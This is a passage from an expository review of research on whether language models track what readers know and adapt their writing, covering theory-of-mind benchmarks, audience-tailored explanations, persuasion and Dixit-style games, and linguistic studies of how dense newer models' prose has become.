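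GPT-5.5 had the highest strict FANToM score in the rerun, but it is also one of the two models that wrote something like "the result is 10, not 5" in a document meant for new readers. So a model can do well on these questions and still write as if its readers had the context. The rerun has no scores for the other model, Claude Fable 5, or for Opus 5.5, which came out later.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap within a single test. Each of its 1,147 stories is two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The testers ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, then whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. Finally, they say that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable. Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know about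 the mould, will pay, and acted reasonably. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", which might give the answer away.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, including GPT-5, which a later version of the paper added. Guessing would give 50% for each question.

| Model | Is the character aware? | What will they do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
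| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The newer models in the table almost always correctly identify what Mary doesn't know. They do much worse when they have to use this without a reminder, and scores well below 50 mean they aren't just guessing. They tend to give the answer that would be right if Mary had the information they have, an error called the curse of knowledge. Scores on all three questions have risen since GPT-3.5, but not steadily. GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on the two harder questions.

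Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably fix this. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. In its reasoning, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but it didn't address how the neighbour could know.

The last question in each story is arguably ambiguous. Someone might call it unreasonable to buy mouldy chips because of what happens next, without thinking that Mary knew about the mould. A model that judged the outcome in this way would score badly even if it had kept track of what she knew. The question about what she will do doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got it wrong more than a third of the time.

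Reminding the models of their own answers helped far more. Gu and colleagues put the first question and the model's answer into the prompt before asking the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 percent at predicting behaviour, and from 24.9 to 84.1 percent at judging it. GPT-4o also improved, but got only 42.2 percent of the judgements right. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state changed little. At least for Claude, then, most of the problem was a failure to apply what it could already work out. Likewise, an agent might correctly say, if asked, that the manager hasn't seen the files, and still write a report that assumes the manager has.

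### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. We usually assume that people who can predict someone's behaviour will act on the prediction, but with language models this has to be tested.

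Their simplest test is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the opponent's next move correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the average number of points per round that the model gives up compared with the best possible play:

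$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r\** is what the best strategy would have scored in a round, and *r* is what the model scored. Random play gives a regret of about 1 because it scores 0 on average, while perfect play scores 1 point every round.

Llama 2 70B Chat predicted its opponent's moves correctly 92.1 percent of the time. Its regret would have been 0.119 if it had played the winning reply to each prediction, but it was 0.857, not much better than random play. A simple program that learned by trial and error which moves earned points had a regret of 0.083. Llama 3 70B, a newer model, had a regret of 0.238 even when the experimenters told it what its opponent was about to do.

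One reply from game theory is that playing all three moves equally often is the safe strategy, since no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against an opponent who plays optimally, but against one who always plays rock, it wins only about a third of the rounds, while paper would win them all. The people who use language models also aren't playing against them.

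The gap may have little to do with understanding other minds. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of it to difficulty reasoning over a long history of rounds, and a newer reasoning model, based on DeepSeek-R1, did far better against opponents that never changed their move. Its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the simple trial-and-error program's, even though it predicted those moves correctly only 63.7 percent of the time. Against an opponent that responded to its moves, its regret rose to 0.906.

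So reasoning can close the gap in easy cases, but a model can still have one ability without the other, and a higher or lower score on questions about beliefs doesn't guarantee better or worse writing. The difficulty with long histories is also a concern for reports, because an agent that has worked for hours writes its report from a very long context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind a "knowing-doing gap". The argument is still influential, but the experiments behind it used models that are now old, and a game with three moves is very different from a report. Tests in which the model has to write to a particular person are more direct evidence.

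### Is there a single theory behind the answers?

A person's theory of mind should work the same way whether the subject is fruit or films. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is true of GPT-4o, using two invented worlds. In one, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about which fruit is in each and likes some fruits more than others. He should open the box unless he believes it holds only fruit he dislikes. In the other world, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has similar beliefs and preferences about genres. Every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other.

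GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning in both worlds, and it would have passed an ordinary benchmark. But its predictions in the fruit world correlated only moderately with its predictions about films, at 0.48, when a single underlying theory should give a correlation close to 1. The correlation was 0.78 when GPT-4o had to work out a character's beliefs from their actions, but only 0.18 when it had to work out what they liked.

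Muchovej and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent. They showed it an action, asked what the character must have believed or wanted, and then checked whether it would predict the same action from that belief or desire. Often it didn't. They conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a consistent causal model of how minds produce behaviour, whether human-like or not.

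But waiting 90 minutes for a film may not be equivalent to walking 50 steps. A sensible person might expect Jason to cross a room for an orange but not expect a tourist to wait that long for a romance. That alone would lower the correlation between the two worlds, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent within one world. The experiment also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but leave open whether larger ones could develop a real theory of mind.

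How a model gets its answers may matter, because success in one setting may not extend to another. Riemer and colleagues think it doesn't matter, since an agent can adapt perfectly well to a partner without an explicit model of the partner's mind. But GPT-4o's predictions carried over poorly from a scenario about a fruit basket to one about a film festival, and a progress report for an absent manager differs from both much more than they differ from each other.

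## Do models fit an explanation to the reader they are given?

Models change what they write when the prompt says who will read it, but the result often suits that reader less well than a text a person chose or wrote. They do worse when they have to find out what the other person knows. The evidence comes from experiments in which models describe, explain or persuade.

### Describing New York to a stranger

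Ryskin and colleagues adapted the postcard experiment for language models. They collected 80 photographs, two of each of 20 landmarks in New York and 20 in San Francisco, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 to describe them. Half of the requests came from a user who lived and worked in the city, and half came from a user who lived in "an isolated region outside the US" and had never been abroad.

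When the user asked only for a description, GPT-4o wrote an average of 75.4 words for the local and 87.9 for the stranger, a difference of 12.5. The difference was 12.6 words for Gemini 1.5 and 38.9 for GPT-4-turbo. Proper nouns made up about 3 percent of GPT-4o's words for the local (roughly two per description) and 1 percent for the stranger (fewer than one). The New Yorkers in the original experiment made the same adjustment.

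The user's purpose mattered too. When the user wanted to remember the description and retell it to people back home, GPT-4o used almost no names for the stranger (0.3 percent of words, compared with 4.4 percent for the local). When the user wanted to draw the scene from the description alone, GPT-4o wrote 159 words for the local and 161 for the stranger. The similar lengths seem sensible, since someone drawing a building needs to know its shape whether or not they know its name.

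Word counts don't show whether the longer descriptions were useful, because nobody tried to recognise a building from them. The prompt was also unusually helpful, since users rarely describe their readers so directly.

### Three levels of schooling

A harder test is to explain the same thing to people with very different educations. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" for adults who had finished elementary school, high school or graduate school. Participants who didn't know an explanation's intended level judged which of these groups it suited. Across 400 questions, the majority judgment matched the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

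The researchers also picked explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and these matched 79 percent of the time. The levels were bound to look different, because the elementary explanations came from a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" and the graduate ones from journals and research papers, but anyone with a search engine could have done the same.

Participants placed most of GPT-4's explanations at high-school level, roughly the level it used when the prompt didn't mention a reader. They placed some answers meant for graduates at elementary-school level. The questions that got these oversimplified answers tended to resemble ones people ask on the forum. Joshi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned to answer such questions simply. If so, it wrote partly for a question's usual audience, even when the prompt named a different one.

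In a second experiment, people judged whether explanations were informative to them, meaning that they learned something new they could connect to something they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that earlier participants had placed at the right level. This should have helped GPT-4, but the web explanations were still about 20 percent more informative in relative terms. For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level answer was informative for only 19 percent of questions.

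These experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well do better. There is little newer evidence, but some of it points the same way. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compares explanations of why a system recommended something to a user. The explanations for lay users avoided jargon, but adding information about the recommender system to the prompt changed the reading-ease score more than stating the user's expertise did. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), participants identified the intended reader of an explanation more often than chance, though they found explanations for non-experts hardest to recognise. There were only five participants, all computer scientists.

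### What readers understood

Few researchers have checked whether readers learn more from text that a model has adapted for them. The largest study, Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025), gave 4,563 people difficult texts on subjects they had no background in, such as law, finance and medicine. Participants read either the original or a version that Gemini had simplified, then answered multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3 to 48.2 percent overall, and by 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers.

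A model can make specialist writing easier for outsiders, at least with the right prompt. The researchers used a prompt that an automatic process had revised through 824 rounds, and an ordinary request to "make this simpler" might achieve less. They also compared the simplified texts only with the originals, not with a competent human editor's versions, which might have helped readers more.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared summaries of biomedical papers written by a model and by people. The 150 readers, none with medical training, rated the model's summaries about as highly as the human ones, but answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. The researchers also asked the model for versions that put simplicity first, and readers rated those lowest for simplicity. The readers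 were online workers, and only about a third of their answers met the researchers' stricter checks on attention and reading time. The comparison used all the answers, so it is probably noisy.

Formulas that estimate a text's difficulty from features such as word and sentence length don't show whether it suits a particular reader, because they don't account for which terms that reader knows. Their results also vary between studies. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, they rated the model's summaries as easier than the human ones. In *Not too long do read* (2025), which covers very short summaries of scientific papers, the same kind of formula rated the models' summaries as harder than both the human ones and the original abstracts.

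People's preferences can also be misleading. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists reading summaries from outside their field chose a model's simplified version as easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model sometimes replaced exact terms such as "NP-hard" with vaguer phrases, which may help outsiders but annoy specialists. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), learners gained no more from a model's explanations than from working alone, even though other models had rated those explanations highly. Short explanations by experts did help learners who had started out ahead.

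### Explaining experts better than experts do

One recent result favours the models. Experts often have skills they can't explain, known as tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could put this knowledge into words. They gave it 320 conversations between maths tutors and children, each ending with a child's mistake, a novice's reply and an expert teacher's reply, and it wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They compared these steps with a three-step framework from earlier research, based on interviews with four expert tutors.

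People who had never tutored maths then replied to five such mistakes, with or without a guide. On a ten-point scale, those without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' framework the gap was 0.43, and with GPT-4o's guide it disappeared. GPT-4o could compare hundreds of expert replies with novice replies to the same mistakes, an advantage many human explainers lack. Novices did no better with a guide it wrote without seeing the conversations than with the experts' framework.

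GPT-4o also did the scoring. xAI's Grok gave similar results, and eight experienced tutors checked a sample of 40 replies. The tutors agreed well with GPT-4o about how caring a reply was (a rank correlation of 0.79) and less well about how useful it was (0.54). Replies written with GPT-4o's guide scored higher for caring than those written with the experts' framework, but there was no significant difference in usefulness. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60 percent of the replies from people who used it opened with something like "Great job". This is good advice that a beginner can follow at once, but nobody measured whether children learned more.

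The experiment shows that a model can turn examples into instructions that beginners can use, a task that the curse of knowledge makes hard for experts. It is weaker evidence about whether the model can tell what a given beginner doesn't know, since everyone in a group received the same guide.

### Does the model notice what the listener has learned?

In all of these experiments, someone decided in advance who the reader was or what they needed. In a conversation, people also shorten their descriptions as the listener learns more. Ryskin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo do the same. A user sent the model a row of five pictures and asked what they were and how they were arranged, then twice sent the same pictures in a new order.

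The models shortened their descriptions from the first reply to the second, as people do, but at least partly because the user's messages had become shorter too. GPT-4o's descriptions shrank by about 40 words and GPT-4-turbo's by about 68. When the researchers kept the messages at about the same length, GPT-4o's descriptions didn't shrink, and GPT-4-turbo's shrank by half as much. In a version with 16 pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second description was about 34 words longer than its first.

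The user had already read a description of every picture and knew just as much in both cases, so a model that kept track of this should have shortened its descriptions both times. Ryskin and colleagues conclude that the models were probably responding to simpler features of the user's messages, which they could have learned to do from conversations in which both sides gradually say less.

The experiment isn't conclusive, because the longer messages also asked for more. In the shortening version, the user's last message asked whether the arrangement had changed, which one word could answer. In the constant-length version, the user asked the model to explain how it had changed. It is also unknown whether people would react to the two versions in the same way. However, GPT-4o didn't simply copy the length of the messages. When the user gave curt commands that became shorter, it didn't shorten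 its description until the third reply.

### Finding out what someone knows and wants

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose policy A over policies B and C. The persuader can't reliably win without learning about the target. In one version, each policy affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts about these effects, but the target knows only five. The target starts out preferring C and will choose B if it learns everything. It will choose A only if it learns the right facts and not the others.

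In the first experiment, the target was a computer program with assigned preferences. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask. The later experiments replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned preferences or acted on their own preferences. The table shows how often, in percent, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders won.

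| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 65 | 29 | 22 |
| Person playing a role | 51 | 66 | 34 | 35 |
| Person with their own views | 43 | 94 | 37 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 did far better than people when it could see what the target knew. When it couldn't, it did no better than a player revealing facts at random, who would win 7.5 to 10 percent of the time. In those games, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, and revealed 5.3 facts. That was about twice as many facts as people revealed, and more than o3 revealed when it could see the target's knowledge.

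This looks like a failure to work out what the target needs to hear, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. The model may have trouble planning several steps ahead or remembering what it has learned, or it may have done badly because its partner was so unhelpful. People weren't very good at the game either. o3 dates from April 2025, so later models might do better.

The results with human targets are harder to interpret. When o3 had to persuade people playing a role, it won about half of the hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. The researchers calculated that the program would have accepted A in only 2 percent of those games. Human targets volunteered what they cared about, and they may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. A cooperative listener can therefore make up for much of what the model fails to find out. The samples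 were small, however. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded many others because the human target hadn't initially made the choice that fitted their preferences.

### Shared stories

For something to be common ground, each person must know that the other knows it. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Beneath the Surface* with a game based on *Dixit*, a board game. Four players hold picture cards. One player, the storyteller, picks a card and gives a clue about it. The other three each add a card that might fit the clue, then vote on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some, but not all, of them guess correctly.

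The models usually gave clues that were too obvious. For each of the seven models, more than half of the clues let every other player guess the card. GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department" for a picture of a many-headed dragon.

The researchers then gave two of the players a set of stories that the other two hadn't seen, and told them who shared it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 30 to 50 percent fewer obvious clues. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a card with a picture of a turkey and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, which only its partner could recognise. In many other cases, the models mentioned a story but still made the card obvious to everyone.

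Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 played with the same stories, but the researchers told them this only in some games. When told, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the shared stories in its written reasoning 96 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did so 91 percent of the time. When not told, they showed awareness of the overlap 5 and 10 percent of the time. Both could remember the previous three rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still drew most of its clues from the stories, so there should have been signs of the overlap to notice. GPT-5 largely stopped using the stories when it wasn't told, and its score as storyteller fell from 4.8 to 1.2. A perfect player would score about 11.

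Gemini 2.5 Pro used the stories in 83 percent of its clues without being told that anyone else had read them, and it rarely considered in its written reasoning whether anyone had. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories influenced its clues simply by being in its context. This did no harm in the game, where its partner happened to know the stories, but the same habit would confuse an outside reader of a report. Models don't write down everything that affects their answers, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have considered its partner more often than its written reasoning suggests.

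Sharing stories didn't guarantee good clues in the other games either. In one game, a player had to hint at a point on a scale, such as between "ephemeral" and "permanent", so that a teammate would guess it more closely than the opposing team. Models succeeded about a third of the time. They could usually find a link to the stories but misjudged how their teammate would interpret it. In another game, a model had to write a story whose hidden meaning some readers would understand and others wouldn't. The best models succeeded 22 percent of the time.

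### Letting the reader ask

If models are poor at inferring what readers don't know, readers can tell them. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read summaries of medical research. For three papers, they read a summary by the paper's authors or editors. For three others, they first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. Participants averaged 9.83 on comprehension questions about the personalised summaries and 9.03 on questions about the human ones. Of the 50, 27 did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse.

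This is the best result for models among the comprehension tests, and it comes from the newest models. But everyone read the human summaries first, so practice may have contributed to the result. Discussing a paper with a chatbot may also teach people something, whatever summary they read afterwards. Readers' ratings of the summaries were unrelated to how much they understood.

Chan and colleagues also tried giving models a profile of the reader instead of a conversation. The profile came from a survey about the person's health knowledge, interests and habits. It raised the share of readers' chatbot questions that GPT-5.2's summaries covered from 43 to 56 percent, so even a fairly detailed description of a person left almost half of that person's questions unanswered. The profile also lowered the share of added explanations that an automatic check could confirm from medical abstracts, from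 64 to 51 percent. Some of the unconfirmed explanations may have been true, but a model that explains more to suit its reader has more chances to be wrong.

Other researchers are building systems that estimate the reader's knowledge before answering. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) presents a system that asks the user questions first, although the simulations use another language model as the user. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a less intrusive system that judges expertise from how the user words and types a question. Neither system helps with an outside reader, because that reader never types anything to the model.

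For such a reader, the model has only a description, if there is one, and whatever it can infer from the task. Models generally use a description, though they may pitch the text at the wrong level. Without one, they tended to miss what the other side knew, even when they could have asked or noticed. In the games, this mostly made them say too much, whereas the users who complained in 2026 say that Claude explains too little. A writer who doesn't keep track of the reader can make either mistake, so these experiments can't explain why the newer models seem to have moved towards explaining too little.

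## Has the writing of newer models become harder to follow?

Nobody seems to have tested how well outside readers understand reports on the same task from successive model versions. The existing evidence is less direct. Linguists have counted constructions that slow readers down, a marketing agency has compared models' word use with people's, and reviewers and developers have described individual models. These sources suggest that the leading models of 2026 write denser English than people do, but not that each version is denser than the last. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, writes more plainly than Opus 5.

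### Constructions that slow readers down

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, published by Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald in October 2026, is the most detailed study. It counts how often 14 models used constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more effortful reading. The table gives an example of each construction from the models' output, with a plainer wording.

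| Construction | Example from a model | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | We checked that every behavioural test fails on the original code |
| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | You won't learn any chords while you're still "deciding" and the guitar sits in the corner |
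| Object relative clause without "that" | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" | a first name that nobody around him has |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry bites" | Puzzle patterns where this asymmetry causes a problem |

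Readers slow down at words they didn't expect, so the researchers counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large sample of human text. They also used a simple statistical model to estimate how surprising each word was after the two before it. To follow the first example, a reader has to know that programmers call a failing test "red", and then work out that failure on the old code is good because it shows that the test detects the bug.

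A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. When eight words separate two linked words, such as "guitar" and "teaches", the reader has to remember the first until reaching the second. Longer sentences can contain longer links, so the researchers adjusted for sentence length and left out sentences of more than 30 words. Their measure would therefore miss a model that had only started to write longer sentences.

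In an object relative clause, the noun is the object of the verb that follows, as in "the house that the contractors built". Dropping "that" removes a signal that a new clause has begun. A stack of nouns can leave readers unsure which words belong together, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". When a noun is used as a verb, or an inanimate thing is said to bite, readers may have to reinterpret the sentence. Most of these constructions are shorter than their alternatives, so the researchers suspected that something in training rewards brevity.

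These counts don't show whether the reader has the context. "The result is 10, not 5" would pass as easy English even if the reader didn't know where the 5 came from. "Fleet-storm collapse" would count as a stack of nouns, but so would a technical term that every reader knows. The study measures compression, and it detects assumed context only when an undefined label is also unusual English.

### Comparing models with people and with paraphrases

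Nine of the models were at or near the frontier in September 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: two versions of Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3.

Twelve of the 14 models chatted for up to 12 turns with another model that played the user. These chats covered ten everyday topics, such as whether to take up the guitar at 40. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five software projects and answered questions from a simulated project owner. All 14 wrote ten essays for each of seven school assignments. Every model received the same opening messages, and almost all of them ran in the same software, which makes the comparison between versions fairer.

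The simulated owner saw only the model's messages to it, not the files, commands or changes. Each coding session ended with a request to write a summary to a file so the work could continue later. A handover like this is what an outside reader would most need to understand, but the researchers left the replies to that request out of their analysis.

The models' writing was compared with human writing: film and television subtitles for the chats, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding, and 2,934 good essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Each text was also compared with a paraphrase of itself, which a translation program made by turning every sentence into Japanese and back. This kept roughly the same content but replaced the wording. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it in your calendar", the model had a more ordinary phrase available and didn't use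 it. Comparing a coding report with its paraphrase helps separate its style from its subject, which would produce rare words whoever wrote it.

The method is imperfect because translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so lively human prose would probably change too. The program also processed one sentence at a time, so it might turn "verified red" into something easy to read but wrong.

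### Which models use them most

In all three settings, almost all of the larger models used rare word sequences more often than their paraphrases did. In most cases, they also used more nouns as verbs, more inanimate subjects and more object relative clauses without "that". They used fewer of these clauses with "that", so they seem more likely to leave out optional words.

The nine larger models also used rare sequences and inanimate subjects more often than people did. But the researchers could make these two comparisons only for the essays, and schoolchildren wrote the human essays. An experienced adult would probably use more unusual word pairs than a 14-year-old does, so the paraphrases are better evidence. In the chats, most of the larger models had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" than film subtitles did, but subtitles are only a loose match for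 a conversation about whether to rent or buy a home.

Translation changed the Llama models' text little, so the translation program doesn't make everything much plainer. It also changed little in the text of Olmo's base version, which had only gone through pretraining. The effects were larger in the Olmo version trained to follow instructions, and in the version trained to reason they were as large as in the frontier models. All three Olmo versions have 7 billion parameters and belong to the same release, so neither age nor size can explain the difference between them, which probably comes from the training after pretraining.

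The effects were smaller in the essays. Translation didn't shorten the essays' dependencies, and it significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models. The researchers suggest that long exchanges encourage compression, whereas an essay answers a single prompt. Alternatively, models may follow the conventions of the many school essays in their training data. Comparing the first and twelfth replies in the same chats would help decide between these explanations.

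The study directly compares only one older model with its successor, and the newer one did better. Opus 5.5 scored lower (lower is better) than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95 percent intervals didn't overlap. If each comparison were a coin toss, Opus 5.5 would score lower on at least 19 about once in 9,000 tries. The measures overlap, so the true odds are less extreme, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. It also fits the Anthropic engineer's remark that Opus 5.5 strikes a better balance.

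Opus 5 also wrote the replies in all three coding sessions that ended early because the replies had grown too long, so a model that compresses its sentences can evidently still write too many of them.

The study therefore doesn't show that models' writing has become harder to read over time. Its Llama models date from 2024, but they are also far smaller than the frontier models, and nobody ran an older frontier model such as GPT-4o on the same tasks. A popular account, Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026), nevertheless presents the results as a decline.

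The researchers did not have anyone read the texts and answer questions about them. The evidence that these constructions are difficult comes from earlier experiments on human language. People who work with Claude every day may have stopped noticing the constructions, and the researchers accept that exposure could make some of this language easier to understand.

### What a length penalty does to grammar

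To test whether pressure for brevity could cause such changes, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn descriptions of events into sentences. One description has a man mailing a book to some children. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward for each answer was

$$R = \text{correct} \times \text{well-formed} - \lambda \times \text{number of tokens}$$

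The first two terms are 1 or 0, and λ is the penalty for each token, which was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Half of the runs also had a restraint, of strength β = 0.04, that penalised the model for drifting from its original habits. In theory, the best response to both pressures multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter version by

$$e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

where Δ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose a model originally chose each version half the time. If the shorter one saves a single token, the model should end up choosing it 56 percent of the time with the smallest penalty, 68 percent with the middle one and 92 percent with the largest. Without the restraint, the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

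Without the restraint, every penalty led the model to drop the optional "that" in over 98 percent of its correct answers, whereas runs with no penalty ended up anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. With the restraint, the preference for the shorter version rose more gradually.

The habit also spread to phrases the model hadn't been trained on, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)". It spread less to unrelated constructions. Only one of the four tested changed, with "the old house's roof" replacing "the roof of the old house", and this happened only without the restraint.

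People also drop "that", but they are more likely to keep it when the next words are hard to predict, and a model that always drops it doesn't make this adjustment. The experiment shows that a small penalty per token can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for dense prose. But "He knew the answer was wrong" is clear to any reader without extra context. The experiment can't show whether anything similar happened to Claude, because that depends on how Anthropic trained it.

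### Resemblance to human writing

Graphite, a digital marketing agency, compared more versions for Druck's *AI Tells* (2026). It collected 10,000 web articles by people and had nine models write a total of 90,000 articles on the same topics. It then measured how much each model's overall word use differed from people's, with 0 meaning no difference.

Franzen reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) that Opus 5.5, which Graphite added later, scored 0.052, compared with 0.064 for Opus 5. Lower scores are closer to human writing. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 was also closer to human writing than Opus 4, and Astra was further from it than GPT-4.1. Graphite's chief executive told Franzen that there was no steady progression towards better or worse.

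A text can resemble human writing in its word use and still be hard to understand. A score based on how often each word occurs wouldn't change if someone shuffled all the words in an article. The phrase "the cache fix" uses only ordinary words, but an outside reader wouldn't know what it refers to.

Each model also wrote its articles from one fixed prompt, with no earlier draft or conversation to correct. Astra still used phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often as people did. Some of the "It's not X, it's Y" sentences that seem to correct an earlier draft or conversation are therefore probably just a habit.

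Graphite also scored what Anthropic calls mannered prose, which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Anthropic's example is "a dial worth turning" for "a parameter worth varying". People scored 6.65, Astra 7.91, Opus 5 16.75 and Opus 5.5 10.57. Opus 5 scored 19 percent higher than Opus 4, which puts Opus 4 at about 14. On this measure, Claude's writing became more mannered from Opus 4 to Opus 5, then less mannered in Opus 5.5 than it had been in Opus 4. However, the judge was Opus 5, which may not assess its own style fairly.

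Stock phrases have steadily become less common. Graphite counted the words and patterns that each model uses at least twice as often as people do, and found 3,746 for Opus 4, 3,059 for Opus 4.6, 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has also observed that older models wrote in more templated prose. Templated prose is dull, but it lets readers guess what is coming and skip what they don't need, so a model that uses fewer templates may sound more human but be harder to follow.

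General complaints about style need to be read with care, partly because a text can sound robotic and still be very easy to understand. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes Jared Friedman of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who wrote that current models "sound more robotic" than those of 2024 and 2025. He gave no data, and he was appealing for companies to work on the problem.

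### The newest models

The Fable models show that a newer model can write more clearly in some ways and less clearly in others. Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, called the first Fable "slow and hard to understand", a tool for the keenest users, and called its September successor, Fable 5.1, "Fable for everyone". Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, says that Fable 5.1 uses little unexplained jargon but that its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. It also says that earlier models overused bullet points and bold type in chat, and that Fable 5.1 tends towards the opposite.

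Fable 5.1 also writes fewer updates for the user during long tasks, and its final message may cover only the last step, even though a user who has had fewer updates needs a fuller final report. Developers have to tell the model if their product hides the results of its commands. Otherwise it may run a command to "show" the user something, wrongly assuming that the user can see the output too.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* no longer includes dense prose in its opening list of issues. The list does include "Make reports easy to follow", which concerns people reading final reports or handovers after long tasks. This suggests Anthropic still sees a problem with the kind of text that users complained about most, although a developer's guide can't show how common the problem is. Neither Graphite nor the linguists tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

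### What a fair comparison would need

Every version should first get the same prompts. In a simple example that Fogarty mentions, the site Parse sent 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that "I'd" had become much more common. The software around the model should be the same too, because a coding tool adds its own instructions. Each version should also run at several effort levels, since Anthropic warns that the same level doesn't mean the same amount of thinking in different models.

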